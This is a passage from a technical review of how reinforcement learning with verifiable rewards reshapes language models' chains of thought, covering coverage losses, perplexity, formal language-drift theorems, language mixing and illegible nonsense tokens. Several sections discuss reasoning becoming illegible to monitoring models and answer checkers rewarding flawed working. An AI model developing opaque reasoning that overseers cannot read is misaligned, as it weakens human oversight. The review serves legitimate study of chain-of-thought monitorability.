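Researchers can also count how often each kind of reasoning step occurs, instead of comparing token probabilities. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning with categories such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. The "vocabulary" in the title refers to these labels, so a drop in backtracking does not necessarily mean that a particular word became rarer.

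One study trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by SFT on solutions to logic puzzles, then by RL on the same kinds of puzzle, and tested it on 100 hard olympiad maths problems. RL cut hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08, while passages of computation rose from 4.6 to 8.1. Although the model took fewer exploratory steps, the share of problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 23 to 29 percent.

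To preserve those steps, Maniparambil and colleagues rewarded correct responses that were surprising under the frozen starting model. Responses were about 25,000 tokens long and most tokens were predictable, so average surprise was diluted and hardly varied among responses to the same problem. They averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens instead, which made the differences between responses 10 to 15 times larger.

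With this bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier rate, the rate of hypotheses recovered to about 60 percent of its earlier level, and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts reached 36 percent. The evidence that backtracking caused the gain is weak. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, 3 of its 24 successful responses contained step sequences that the researchers counted as recovering from a failed approach. The researchers also chose the bonus model's checkpoint for its maths performance, which may have made the improvement look larger.

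### Reports that would separate the cases

A study that reports perplexity could add the median and upper percentiles of the change in each token's surprise, and the share of tokens whose surprise changes by more than a stated threshold. These figures would distinguish small changes across all tokens from large changes in a few. The study would need to report rises and falls separately so that they don't cancel out. As with perplexity, the starting model's own responses provide the baseline.

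An average over the 100 most surprising tokens covers 0.4 percent of a 25,000-token response but 20 percent of a 500-token response. Using a fixed percentage of tokens would make responses of different lengths easier to compare.

Percentiles can't distinguish 20 tokens that determine how a problem is solved from 20 odd words if each is 3 nats less likely. To tell them apart, researchers need to list the most affected tokens in context, with their positions, their probabilities under both models and the alternatives the starting model preferred. A cluster of these tokens at the first calculation would suggest a change of method, while unusual words scattered through otherwise familiar working would suggest a change in wording.

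Reading the list may not show which changes are only stylistic, since tokens that look interchangeable can affect what follows. Researchers could test this by replacing one kind of token at a time with the starting model's choice, letting the trained model continue, and comparing accuracy over many samples. If replacing the odd words leaves accuracy unchanged, the model probably didn't need them to solve the problem. If accuracy falls, the wording was affecting the reasoning.

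## Small models trained on unfamiliar maths problems

Sullivan and Koller propose that RLVR changes a model's language when the model has to discover how to solve a kind of problem, but changes it little when the model only has to use existing skills more reliably. Their proposal assumes that RLVR can give a model abilities it lacked before training, which researchers still dispute.

### Problems kept, lost and gained

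Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on existing models in *The Invisible Leash?*. They sampled each trained model and its starting model 4,096 or 8,192 times per maths problem, and at least 1,024 times per problem in other subjects, and recorded which problems each model solved at least once. In the table, "lost" problems are those that only the starting model solved, and "gained" problems are those that only the trained model solved.

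| Trained model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

All five models lost more problems than they gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts has a 37 percent chance of failing all 8,192 attempts, so even an unchanged model sampled twice would appear to gain and lose a few problems. But chance gains and losses should roughly balance, so they don't explain why the ProRL model lost 175 problems and gained only 48. The smaller gap for Phi4 could be due to chance.

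The raw counts also make gains look rarer than they were, because the starting models had already solved most of the problems. The ProRL model lost 6.8 percent of the problems its starting model had solved and gained 5.7 percent of those it had not. For each of the other four models, the share gained was larger than the share lost.

Wu and colleagues describe these figures as counts of correct completions, but the totals equal the number of problems in the benchmarks, so the figures appear to count problems instead. A kept problem is one that both models can solve, possibly by different methods. The counts therefore can't show whether training has taught a model a new way to solve a problem it could already solve.

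In a more controlled test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one maths dataset with either SFT or DAPO, an RLVR method, then gave each version 256 attempts at 1,547 problems. Compared with the starting model, the SFT version gained 101 problems and lost 50, while the DAPO version gained 48 and lost 112. The researchers conclude that the losses come from the RLVR objective itself. But SFT also had the advantage of learning from worked solutions, which can contain methods that the starting model would rarely find by sampling.

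Wu and colleagues also try to prove that RLVR can't leave the starting model's range. If a solution has a probability of exactly zero, the model never samples it, so no update can reward it. Language models don't assign exact zeros, so the proof also covers solutions with a probability below a small threshold $\epsilon$. After $K$ updates of size $\eta$, the probability of such a solution with $T$ tokens is at most

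$$\epsilon\, e^{2\eta T K}.$$

With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and an update size of 0.01, the multiplier is $e^{20{,}000}$, so the bound rules out nothing in practice. The proof also leaves out the effect of shared parameters, which can let success on one problem make the solution to another more likely.

### Perplexity and entropy in the ProRL model

Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the ProRL model and its starting model on reasoning written by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that neither small model solved, ProRL training raised perplexity from 8.76 to 14.91 on Claude's text and from 1.82 to 2.20 on DeepSeek-R1's text. The starting model had undergone supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which probably explains why its perplexity on that model's text was so much lower.

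On the olympiad problems that the ProRL model newly solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for Claude's text and from 1.41 to 1.28 for DeepSeek-R1's. Wu and colleagues infer that the starting model could already have produced the ProRL model's new solutions, though with low probability. But these scores are for text that other models wrote. Testing the inference would require using the starting model to score the ProRL model's own new solutions, preferably token by token, because an average can hide one very improbable step.

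The ProRL model's entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats across five maths benchmarks. Because log perplexity is entropy plus KL divergence, and KL can't be negative, perplexity under the starting model should have risen from about 1.55 to at least 1.68. These perplexities are approximate because Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged each response separately.

The entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, so the model was giving a narrower range of answers even though it had become less predictable from one token to the next. Average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent, so the range narrowed partly because the model gave fewer wrong answers. A rise in perplexity would not have shown the improvement in accuracy or the loss of coverage.

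### Long training and new abilities

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is also a leading example for the other side of the dispute. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its central claim is that long training can make a model solve problems that its starting model could not solve even after many sampled attempts.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained the model on 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 limited how far it moved from a reference model, which NVIDIA periodically replaced with a recent version of the trained one. Single-attempt scores improved by 14.7 percent on maths and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

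The style also changed harmfully in one stage of the training, when the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, which suddenly made its responses longer. NVIDIA added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. This fault could easily have gone unnoticed in perplexity measurements, since repeated text is usually predictable.

Part of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave a correct answer in a form the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. The ProRL model had trained on such puzzles and had learned the expected format. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts and made the checker more tolerant, and they say this is why their results differ from ProRL's. The two papers share four authors, who are therefore partly revising their own earlier work.

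After these corrections, the ProRL model still did better on a few puzzles, including one about dice and one about transforming a row of coloured cells. Wu and colleagues think RLVR taught it to combine steps its starting model could already do separately. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. If the starting model almost never combines the steps, RLVR gives users something they would not have got by sampling that model.

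*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a stronger example. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a family of synthetic puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. The starting model fully solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After RLVR in several stages, the trained model solved all of them. Very rare successes would not show up in 128 attempts, but formatting or a few lucky samples probably don't explain a change from none to all.

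*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the starting model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training, even though overall pass@256 can fall in the same run. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's when training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, but training on easier problems could lower it.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, explain the difference by how much a model can forget. They pretrained a small image classifier mainly on a few common classes, then used GRPO to train it on rare ones. Coverage first rose as the classifier learned the rare classes, then fell as it forgot the common ones. By analogy, a language model that already does well at maths can forget more solutions than it learns, whereas a model facing an unfamiliar task has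 few to forget. The classifier is far simpler than a language model, but the explanation fits both the losses on standard maths benchmarks and the gains on puzzles.

### Teaching three base models school maths

If RLVR can produce new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, it might also produce new language there. Sullivan and Koller start from earlier evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Training should therefore strengthen existing behaviour and leave the language mostly intact, as long as that behaviour is good enough. Otherwise the model has to find solutions further from where it started, and a reward for the answer alone does nothing to keep its reasoning in ordinary English.

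Sullivan and Koller tested this with three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K's school word problems with RLVR, using DAPO, and separately with SFT. The problems are easy for large models, but Llama and Gemma rarely solved them before training, so GSM8K was an inexpensive substitute for a difficult new task. It also includes written solutions for SFT to imitate. After searching for good settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, 30 runs in total.

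None of the base models stopped after answering the problem. They wrote and answered more questions until they reached a limit of 256 tokens. The checker marked only the last answer, so a model could solve the original problem and receive no reward. Sullivan and Koller therefore counted correct first answers separately. The two base-model columns in the table don't overlap, because a response with only one answer counts only in the "last answer" column.

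| Model | Base, first answer | Base, last answer | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Sullivan and Koller add the two base-model figures to estimate that Qwen could already solve 61 percent of the problems, so about two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama rose from a combined 8 percent to 23 percent, and Gemma from 3 to 12 percent. They interpret these gains as clear evidence that both models had discovered new behaviour.

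That interpretation has two weaknesses. Qwen gained 18 percentage points beyond what stopping could explain, compared with 15 for Llama and 9 for Gemma, so its improvement is smaller only relative to its higher starting accuracy. Single-attempt accuracy can also triple without a model gaining new abilities. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues described earlier, training more than quadrupled a base model's accuracy on its training problems but slightly reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts. Sampling the Llama and Gemma base models hundreds of times per problem would show how many of the problems solved after training they could already solve.

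### Measuring legibility with other models

Sullivan and Koller compared the language of the trained models by measuring trace legibility, which is how well another model can follow a piece of reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90 percent of the way through. At each point, they asked three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families to guess the final answer. They gave the models only the reasoning up to that point, without the question.

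A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer the writer went on to give, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose the writer is solving the pen problem and has written "Four pens cost 12 dollars. Adding the notebook at 5 dollars". A reader that guesses 17 has probably followed the calculation, but if the writer then answers 18, the guess counts as wrong because the partial reasoning didn't indicate the writer's answer.

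For each model, Sullivan and Koller subtracted the legibility of SFT reasoning from that of RLVR reasoning at every cut and computed the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the readers followed the RLVR reasoning less well.

The researchers first compared the most accurate checkpoint from each run. Frequent mistakes alone may make a model harder to follow, so they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, using a less accurate SFT checkpoint for Llama and Gemma and a less accurate RLVR checkpoint for Qwen. In a further test, which they call self-legibility, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method.

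| Readers and checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three other models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other seeds, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

RLVR reasoning was less legible than SFT reasoning for Llama and Gemma but about equally legible for Qwen, as the hypothesis predicts. Matching accuracy barely changed these results, so extra mistakes don't explain them. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the scale of the horizontal axis. If the axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of about 27 percentage points. If each cut counts as one unit, the gap is less than 3 points.

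The comparison also doesn't show which training method changed the writing. SFT taught the models to imitate GSM8K's clear, short solutions, so it may have made their reasoning more legible than before, while RLVR may have left it much the same. Measuring the legibility of the base models' reasoning would show whether this happened.

The legibility score also depends on when a text reveals its answer. A text that says "The cost is 100 − 30 = 70" and then repeats the result in a final sentence gives the answer well before the last cut, so it may score higher than a text that ends with the calculation, even if a person would find both equally clear. Weak readers also add uncertainty, because models with about a billion parameters can follow a sentence correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong.

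Sullivan and Koller conclude from the self-legibility results that each RLVR run on Llama and Gemma developed its own unusual language. If so, a second model trained on the same problems might be no better at monitoring the first. But the scores could also reflect how well the models read. RLVR taught these models to solve complete questions, so they may be poor at continuing a partial solution without its question, whoever wrote it. Qwen's high score of 0.56 suggests that the reader's skill matters, since Qwen was much better at maths after RLVR than after SFT. Having RLVR models read SFT reasoning would distinguish the two explanations.

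### What the drifted reasoning looks like

The appendix to the paper prints RLVR and SFT solutions to the same problems. Most of the RLVR text is awkward but understandable. The RLVR Llama model introduces quantities with phrases such as "The number of Siobhan's jewels is", while the SFT version just does the calculation. In that problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the RLVR model writes "2 - 25 = 23", which has the subtraction backwards but gives the right answer.

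The Gemma model mislabels some quantities. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. The model gives 100 as "Lily's total friends", then adds 20 to reach the correct combined total of 120. The arithmetic is valid because the total equals 50 + 50 + 20, but the label is wrong. A checker that tests only the final answer would reward the whole response.

Not all of this strangeness comes from RLVR. The SFT version of Gemma makes the same kind of reversed subtraction in a traffic problem, where it writes "10 - 15 = 5". Sullivan and Koller present the examples as anecdotal. Counting such errors across all the runs would show whether RLVR made them more common.

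To check whether the models used their written reasoning, the researchers replaced the reasoning in a response with text of similar length from another problem and measured how probable the original answer remained. In one Llama RLVR run, its probability fell by an average of 0.69. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer, but this doesn't show that the odd wording helped, because the swap also changed all the numbers. A better test would be to rewrite the same calculation in plain English and measure the answer's probability again.

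Sullivan and Koller didn't measure perplexity, which could have risen or fallen. A base model would probably assign the reversed subtraction a low probability, which would raise perplexity, but repeated openings such as "The number of" are easy to predict and would lower it. Scoring both sets of outputs with the original base models would show whether the reasoning that readers found less legible also had higher perplexity.

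### Whether unfamiliarity caused the difference

The evidence that unfamiliar tasks cause drift comes from three models and one dataset. The task was hard for Llama and Gemma, which showed the difference in legibility, and easier for Qwen, which did not. But Qwen is also 50 percent larger and comes from a different developer with different pretraining data, and any of these differences could have affected its language. Results were fairly repeatable across the five seeds for each model, but repeated runs don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effects of Qwen's other differences.

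Gemma's results also complicate the hypothesis. Gemma had the lowest starting accuracy, so the task should have been least familiar to it, yet its legibility gap was smaller than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for RLVR to change it much. This is plausible because a group of answers that are all wrong provides no learning signal. But under this explanation, greater unfamiliarity could predict either more drift or less, unless researchers specify in advance how hard a task should be.

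A more direct test would keep the model the same and change how familiar the task is. Researchers could use SFT to teach one copy of Llama to solve these problems, then apply the same RLVR to that copy and to an untouched one. They could also train Qwen on a puzzle it can't already solve. If the hypothesis is right, the untouched Llama should drift more than the copy that had SFT, and Qwen should drift on the puzzle even though it barely drifted on GSM8K.

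### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller's theorems use a precise definition of language drift. Let $P$ be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a problem $x$, and let $\pi$ be the model's distribution. The language drift of the model is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

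They assume that texts have a maximum length and that both people and models give every possible text some probability above zero. They treat training as a sequence of models $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_n$. In symbols, the first two theorems, introduced earlier, are

$$\sup_{\text{RLVR}} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{\text{SFT}} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma.$$

Drift under SFT can't exceed a finite number $\gamma$, which depends on the starting model and the SFT data, but RLVR has no such limit.

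The third theorem concerns the cost of limiting drift. Write $R$ for expected reward. For every limit $\epsilon$, there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi).$$

Sullivan and Koller prove the first theorem by constructing a model that increasingly writes one fixed chain of thought for each problem, followed by the right answer. They choose the chain that people would be least likely to write. Reward never falls, and the probability of every other chain approaches zero. Because people do write those other chains, drift grows without limit.

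The same proof works if the fixed chain is an ordinary sentence. Drift becomes infinite because the model stops producing other human text, whatever it writes instead. Sullivan and Koller compare their measure to how much a model has forgotten about writing like a person.

Perplexity under the starting model includes a KL divergence in the opposite order to the one used for language drift, so the two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose people and the starting model both use "so", "therefore" and "hence" 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. After training, the model uses "so" 99.8 percent of the time and each of the others 0.1 percent. Language drift is 2.4 nats, but perplexity under the starting model has fallen from 2.80 to 2.00. If "therefore" and "hence" become another thousand times rarer, drift rises to 5.9 nats and perplexity stays at 2.00.

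Perplexity can also be high when language drift is low. A model might write like a person in half its responses and produce random words in the other half. It still gives every human text at least half its original probability, so its language drift can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats per response, even though a reader would notice the random words immediately. If the starting model's average surprise is 0.3 nats per token for the ordinary text and 10 for the random words, and all the responses are equally long, perplexity is 172.

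The legibility experiment is only a loose test of the first two theorems, because legibility describes the text a model produces, whereas the formal measure of drift depends on how much probability the model still assigns to human-written text. A model that always wrote the same clear solution could score well on legibility and still have enormous drift.

The limit in the second theorem is finite, but it may be so large that it would never constrain a real training run. It depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the SFT data. If people are twice as likely as the SFT data to use each token of some 100-token text, the ratio for that text is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The proof still establishes a real difference between the objectives.

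### Whether higher reward requires stranger language

The third theorem is the most worrying because it seems to mean that researchers must choose between readable reasoning and accuracy. Its proof starts from the model with the highest possible reward, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite language drift. Mixing a little of this model into any other model raises the other model's reward. If the other model already had the highest reward possible within a drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

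This proof doesn't require the reasoning to change, and a model can meet its conditions just by becoming more certain of the final answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but argue that such a change still counts as language drift, for the reason given earlier, that a model reaching right answers from wrong human-like reasoning must have changed what the reasoning means.

Their reply overlooks another possibility, that the model could write the correct human solutions more often. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 10 percent of the time, and a model uses exactly the solutions that people write but chooses a correct one 99.9 percent of the time. Its language drift is 5.9 nats per response, although a person might have written every response. As its remaining errors disappear, its drift grows without limit while its reasoning remains completely legible.

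The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose if its drift were limited. If people solve an easier problem 90 percent of the time, a model that selects from their solutions in the same way can reach 99.99 percent accuracy with only 0.6 nats of drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the amount of drift needed in practice probably varies by task. They haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally, although they plan to. To be informative about legibility, the test would have to penalise changes in the reasoning but let the model become more certain of its answers.

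## Language mixing and illegible reasoning

The small models that Sullivan and Koller trained mostly wrote awkward but understandable sentences. Some larger models have changed more obviously, switching languages partway through their reasoning or including strings of words with no apparent meaning. Researchers have usually tracked these changes by counting words or asking another model to grade the text, so their effect on perplexity mostly has to be inferred.

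### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. During training, its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing came from the base model's pretraining data, most of which was in those two languages.

When training its successor, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

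$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}.$$

The training program adds this to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem written in English, and one of the correct responses is half in Chinese.

| Response | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, language reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all English | +0.58 | +0.90 |
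| Correct, all English | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Correct, half English | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, all English | −1.73 | −1.51 |

With the language reward, the update discourages the mixed response even though its answer is correct. But if the mixed response were the only correct one of the four, its advantage would be +1.73, and training would still reinforce it. The reward therefore discourages mixing mainly on problems that the model can also solve in one language.

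DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by SFT on the same starting examples used for DeepSeek-R1. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths performance was comparable with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in performance because people prefer the more readable text.

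The language reward's effect on accuracy is harder to isolate in the full models. After its first round of RL, which used the language reward, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 73.9 percent on a Chinese maths olympiad, compared with 77.9 and 88.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But DeepSeek-R1 had also begun with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, and the paper attributes an even lower AIME score at an earlier checkpoint, 59.0 percent, to the small size of that set. DeepSeek-R1 also had a higher competitive programming rating than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 1,687 against 1,444.

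### Switching to the stronger language

A model can also stop using the language of the question altogether. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small instruction-tuned models with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into five languages. The table shows four of the runs, with results in percent on translated test problems.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Words in the question's language |
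|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chinese | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |

In the Ukrainian run, accuracy rose sharply between steps 100 and 250, just as the reasoning shifted to English. According to the paper, the model occasionally switched to English while sampling, those responses were more often correct, and each success made English more probable in the next batch. But a large gain evidently doesn't always depend on switching. Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by about as much as in Ukrainian, while most of the reasoning stayed in Thai.

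Training on harder problems made the model more likely to switch away from Korean. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K problems alone, 94.0 percent of the Qwen model's words on the GSM8K test were Korean. When the training set also included harder problems, the share was 14.5 percent. Accuracy on MATH500 was 27.1 percent with GSM8K problems alone and 46.7 percent with the harder problems added, but part of that difference probably comes from training on harder problems, regardless of language.

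A language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run but modestly reduced accuracy. On a Korean general-knowledge test, adding the reward reduced accuracy from 31.5 to 31.0 percent, a difference small enough to be noise.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used a stricter reward. Any response that used a language other than the question's, in the reasoning or the answer, scored −1 overall, even if the answer was right. In the pen problem, a half-Chinese response that was the only correct one of four would have an advantage of −1.73 instead of +1.73. The model would learn to avoid that response and could learn nothing else from the group.

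The starting models were small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they had learned to reason by SFT on its outputs. Before training, only 6 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai were entirely in the question's language. After training, nearly all were, and the model's performance on two multilingual maths benchmarks had improved substantially.

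*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) cites this work as a fix that doesn't reduce accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues combined the strict language reward with two other methods. They first gave the models about 20,000 examples of correct reasoning in the five languages, and during RL they also rewarded intermediate results that matched the model's own English solution to the same problem. Either addition could have offset a loss of accuracy caused by the language reward. Their main score also counts a correct answer only if the whole response is in the right language, so it rises automatically when a model stops answering in English.

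### Greek reasoning that survived training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos studied what happens when a model already reasons in the desired language before RLVR begins. They used SFT to teach several open models to reason in Greek. On 5,156 Greek test questions, SFT raised the share of their Qwen model's responses with predominantly Greek reasoning from 0 to 98.0 percent. They then applied GRPO to this model without a KL penalty, using several rewards. All figures in the table are percentages.

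| Reward | Reasoning in Greek | Accuracy | No answer in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 98.0 | 73.7 | 24.1 |
| Random | 98.1 | 74.0 | 22.1 |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 98.2 | 77.2 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus language | 98.0 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

The large improvement was in format. In the run with no language reward, the share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24.1 to 2.5 percent. The random reward barely changed this share, so the improvement came from what the program rewarded.

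The model kept reasoning in Greek with or without a reward for it. Adding the language reward did not measurably reduce accuracy, but there was no language drift for it to correct. The rise in accuracy over the SFT model is also hard to interpret, because changing only the random seed in an earlier SFT run had moved accuracy by as much as 7.7 points, about twice the apparent gain from RL.

Two of their results may explain why this model kept to Greek when Llama abandoned Ukrainian. RL can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and the Greek model rarely reasoned in another language. The training set contained 800 ordinary Greek questions with eight responses to each. If about 2 percent strayed from Greek, as on the test questions, only about 130 of the 6,400 responses could have taught the model to switch. The model also had little accuracy to gain by switching to English. When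 Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave it the same questions and changed only the language of its reasoning, accuracy differed by 1.4 points, well within the noise.

The run made only one pass over 2,000 prompts, and it trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Longer training might have weakened the model's Greek. But the result suggests that starting RLVR from a model with a firmly established language can work as well as rewarding that language during RLVR.

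### Mixing languages as ordinary usage

Bilingual people often switch languages within a conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Sullivan and Koller mention code-switching when they say it is unclear how far language mixing counts as genuine language drift. If a model defines a quantity in English and does the algebra in Chinese, its chain of thought is still legible to someone who reads both languages.

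Counting words can't distinguish habitual language mixing from a breakdown. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, some models that had kept to the question's language still wrote 15 to 20 percent of their words in English, much of it short linking phrases and technical terms. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise caution that Greek technical writing routinely borrows English terms, so a target of no switching may penalise normal Greek. They did not measure whether such a target made the terminology worse.

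A better test would be whether a bilingual reader can follow the text and whether each word keeps its usual meaning. If both are true, the text hasn't lost meaning, though the mixing is still style drift if it has become more common than in the starting model. It can also be a practical problem for a user who reads only one of the languages.

Perplexity is a poor guide when a model switches languages because it averages over tokens, and some languages need more tokens per word than others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. Suppose a typical word has a surprisal of 1.2 nats under the scoring model in both languages. If an English word takes 1.2 tokens and a Greek word takes 2.9, perplexity is 2.72 in English and 1.51 in Greek. A model that moved from Greek to English would appear to drift towards less probable text, even though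 a typical word was equally predictable in both.

Switching languages completely can also lower perplexity, because a starting model trained mostly on English may predict English reasoning especially well. For example, a 200-token Ukrainian response with an average surprise of 0.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 1.65. An English response of the same length to the same question might begin with one unexpected token at 6 nats and continue at 0.3 nats per token, giving a perplexity of 1.39. Reporting surprise per word would remove the effect of tokenisation, but a researcher would still need to record the response's language to notice the switch.

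### Nonsense in released models

Some text is hard to read in any language. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an announcement of the final steps of some code. They also report that Jose (2025) found passages of apparent nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning by leading models, and that removing those passages considerably reduced performance. Their review says Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found text that was illegible to humans in such models.

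Sullivan and Koller take the drop after removal as evidence that the passages were useful to the model. That is a reasonable reading, but removal changes more than the information in the text. The model may do badly when continuing from edited text that is unlike anything it wrote in training. It also does some computation for each token, so removing tokens reduces the computation it does before the answer, whatever the deleted words meant.

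Researchers could test these possibilities with control edits, such as deleting an equally long passage of redundant but readable text or replacing the nonsense with neutral filler of the same length. If either edit hurt accuracy as much as removing the nonsense did, the nonsense probably did not matter for its meaning. Researchers could also train one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on the cleaned version, so that both could adapt before the comparison.

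### How training can produce nonsense

Sampling temperature is one possible source of odd tokens. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 99.9 percent and divides the remaining 0.1 percent equally among 1,000 odd ones. At temperature 1, it writes about one odd token in every 1,000. At 1.5, which flattens the probabilities, the rate rises to about 91 in every 1,000. At 0.7, it falls to about 3 in a million. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using a temperature of 0.7 in its second stage of RL because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

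When a model happens to use an odd word in a correct solution, GRPO reinforces that word along with the useful steps, which can lead the model to use it regularly. Small samples may favour a few such words by chance, just as they can favour ordinary phrasings.

In informal experiments, researchers deliberately produced this kind of text with two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models with GRPO on maths problems and had another model grade the legibility of some of the reasoning, but did not measure perplexity. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for high entropy, strange words accumulated in several runs while accuracy held steady or rose. On the same school maths problems, few or no strange words accumulated at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus.

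The strange words appeared between passages of clear working. Those passages were enough to reach the answer, so the model seemed to have learned to ignore the strange words. The same words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs, so chance alone doesn't explain which ones survived. Something in the starting model may have favoured them.

The researchers also reversed the usual KL penalty, so that training rewarded the model for moving away from the starting model. The trained model often wrote a normal, correct solution followed by a long tail of random or repeated characters. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3 during training, the reasoning often stayed fully legible despite the same incentive. This suggests that the model had to produce such text by chance before training could reinforce it.

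Limits on length did not produce a compact private language. With a target of 10 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote about 270 and answered 86.5 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 88.8 percent when the target was 500. In a longer run with a gradually tightening target, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. The reasoning was still mostly readable, but there was too little of it to maintain accuracy. Larger models might learn to compress their reasoning better.

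### Shorthand, residue and accidents

Illegible text might be a useful shorthand, a leftover from training that the model doesn't use, or an accident of sampling. These explanations lead to different predictions about the strange tokens and the effect of editing them.

| Explanation | Surprise under the starting model | Surprise under the trained model | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after paraphrase |
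|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | High, at least at first use | Low | Falls | Holds only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning |
| Residue of training | High | Low | Holds once the model adapts | Holds |
| Sampling accident | High | High | Holds or rises | Holds or rises |

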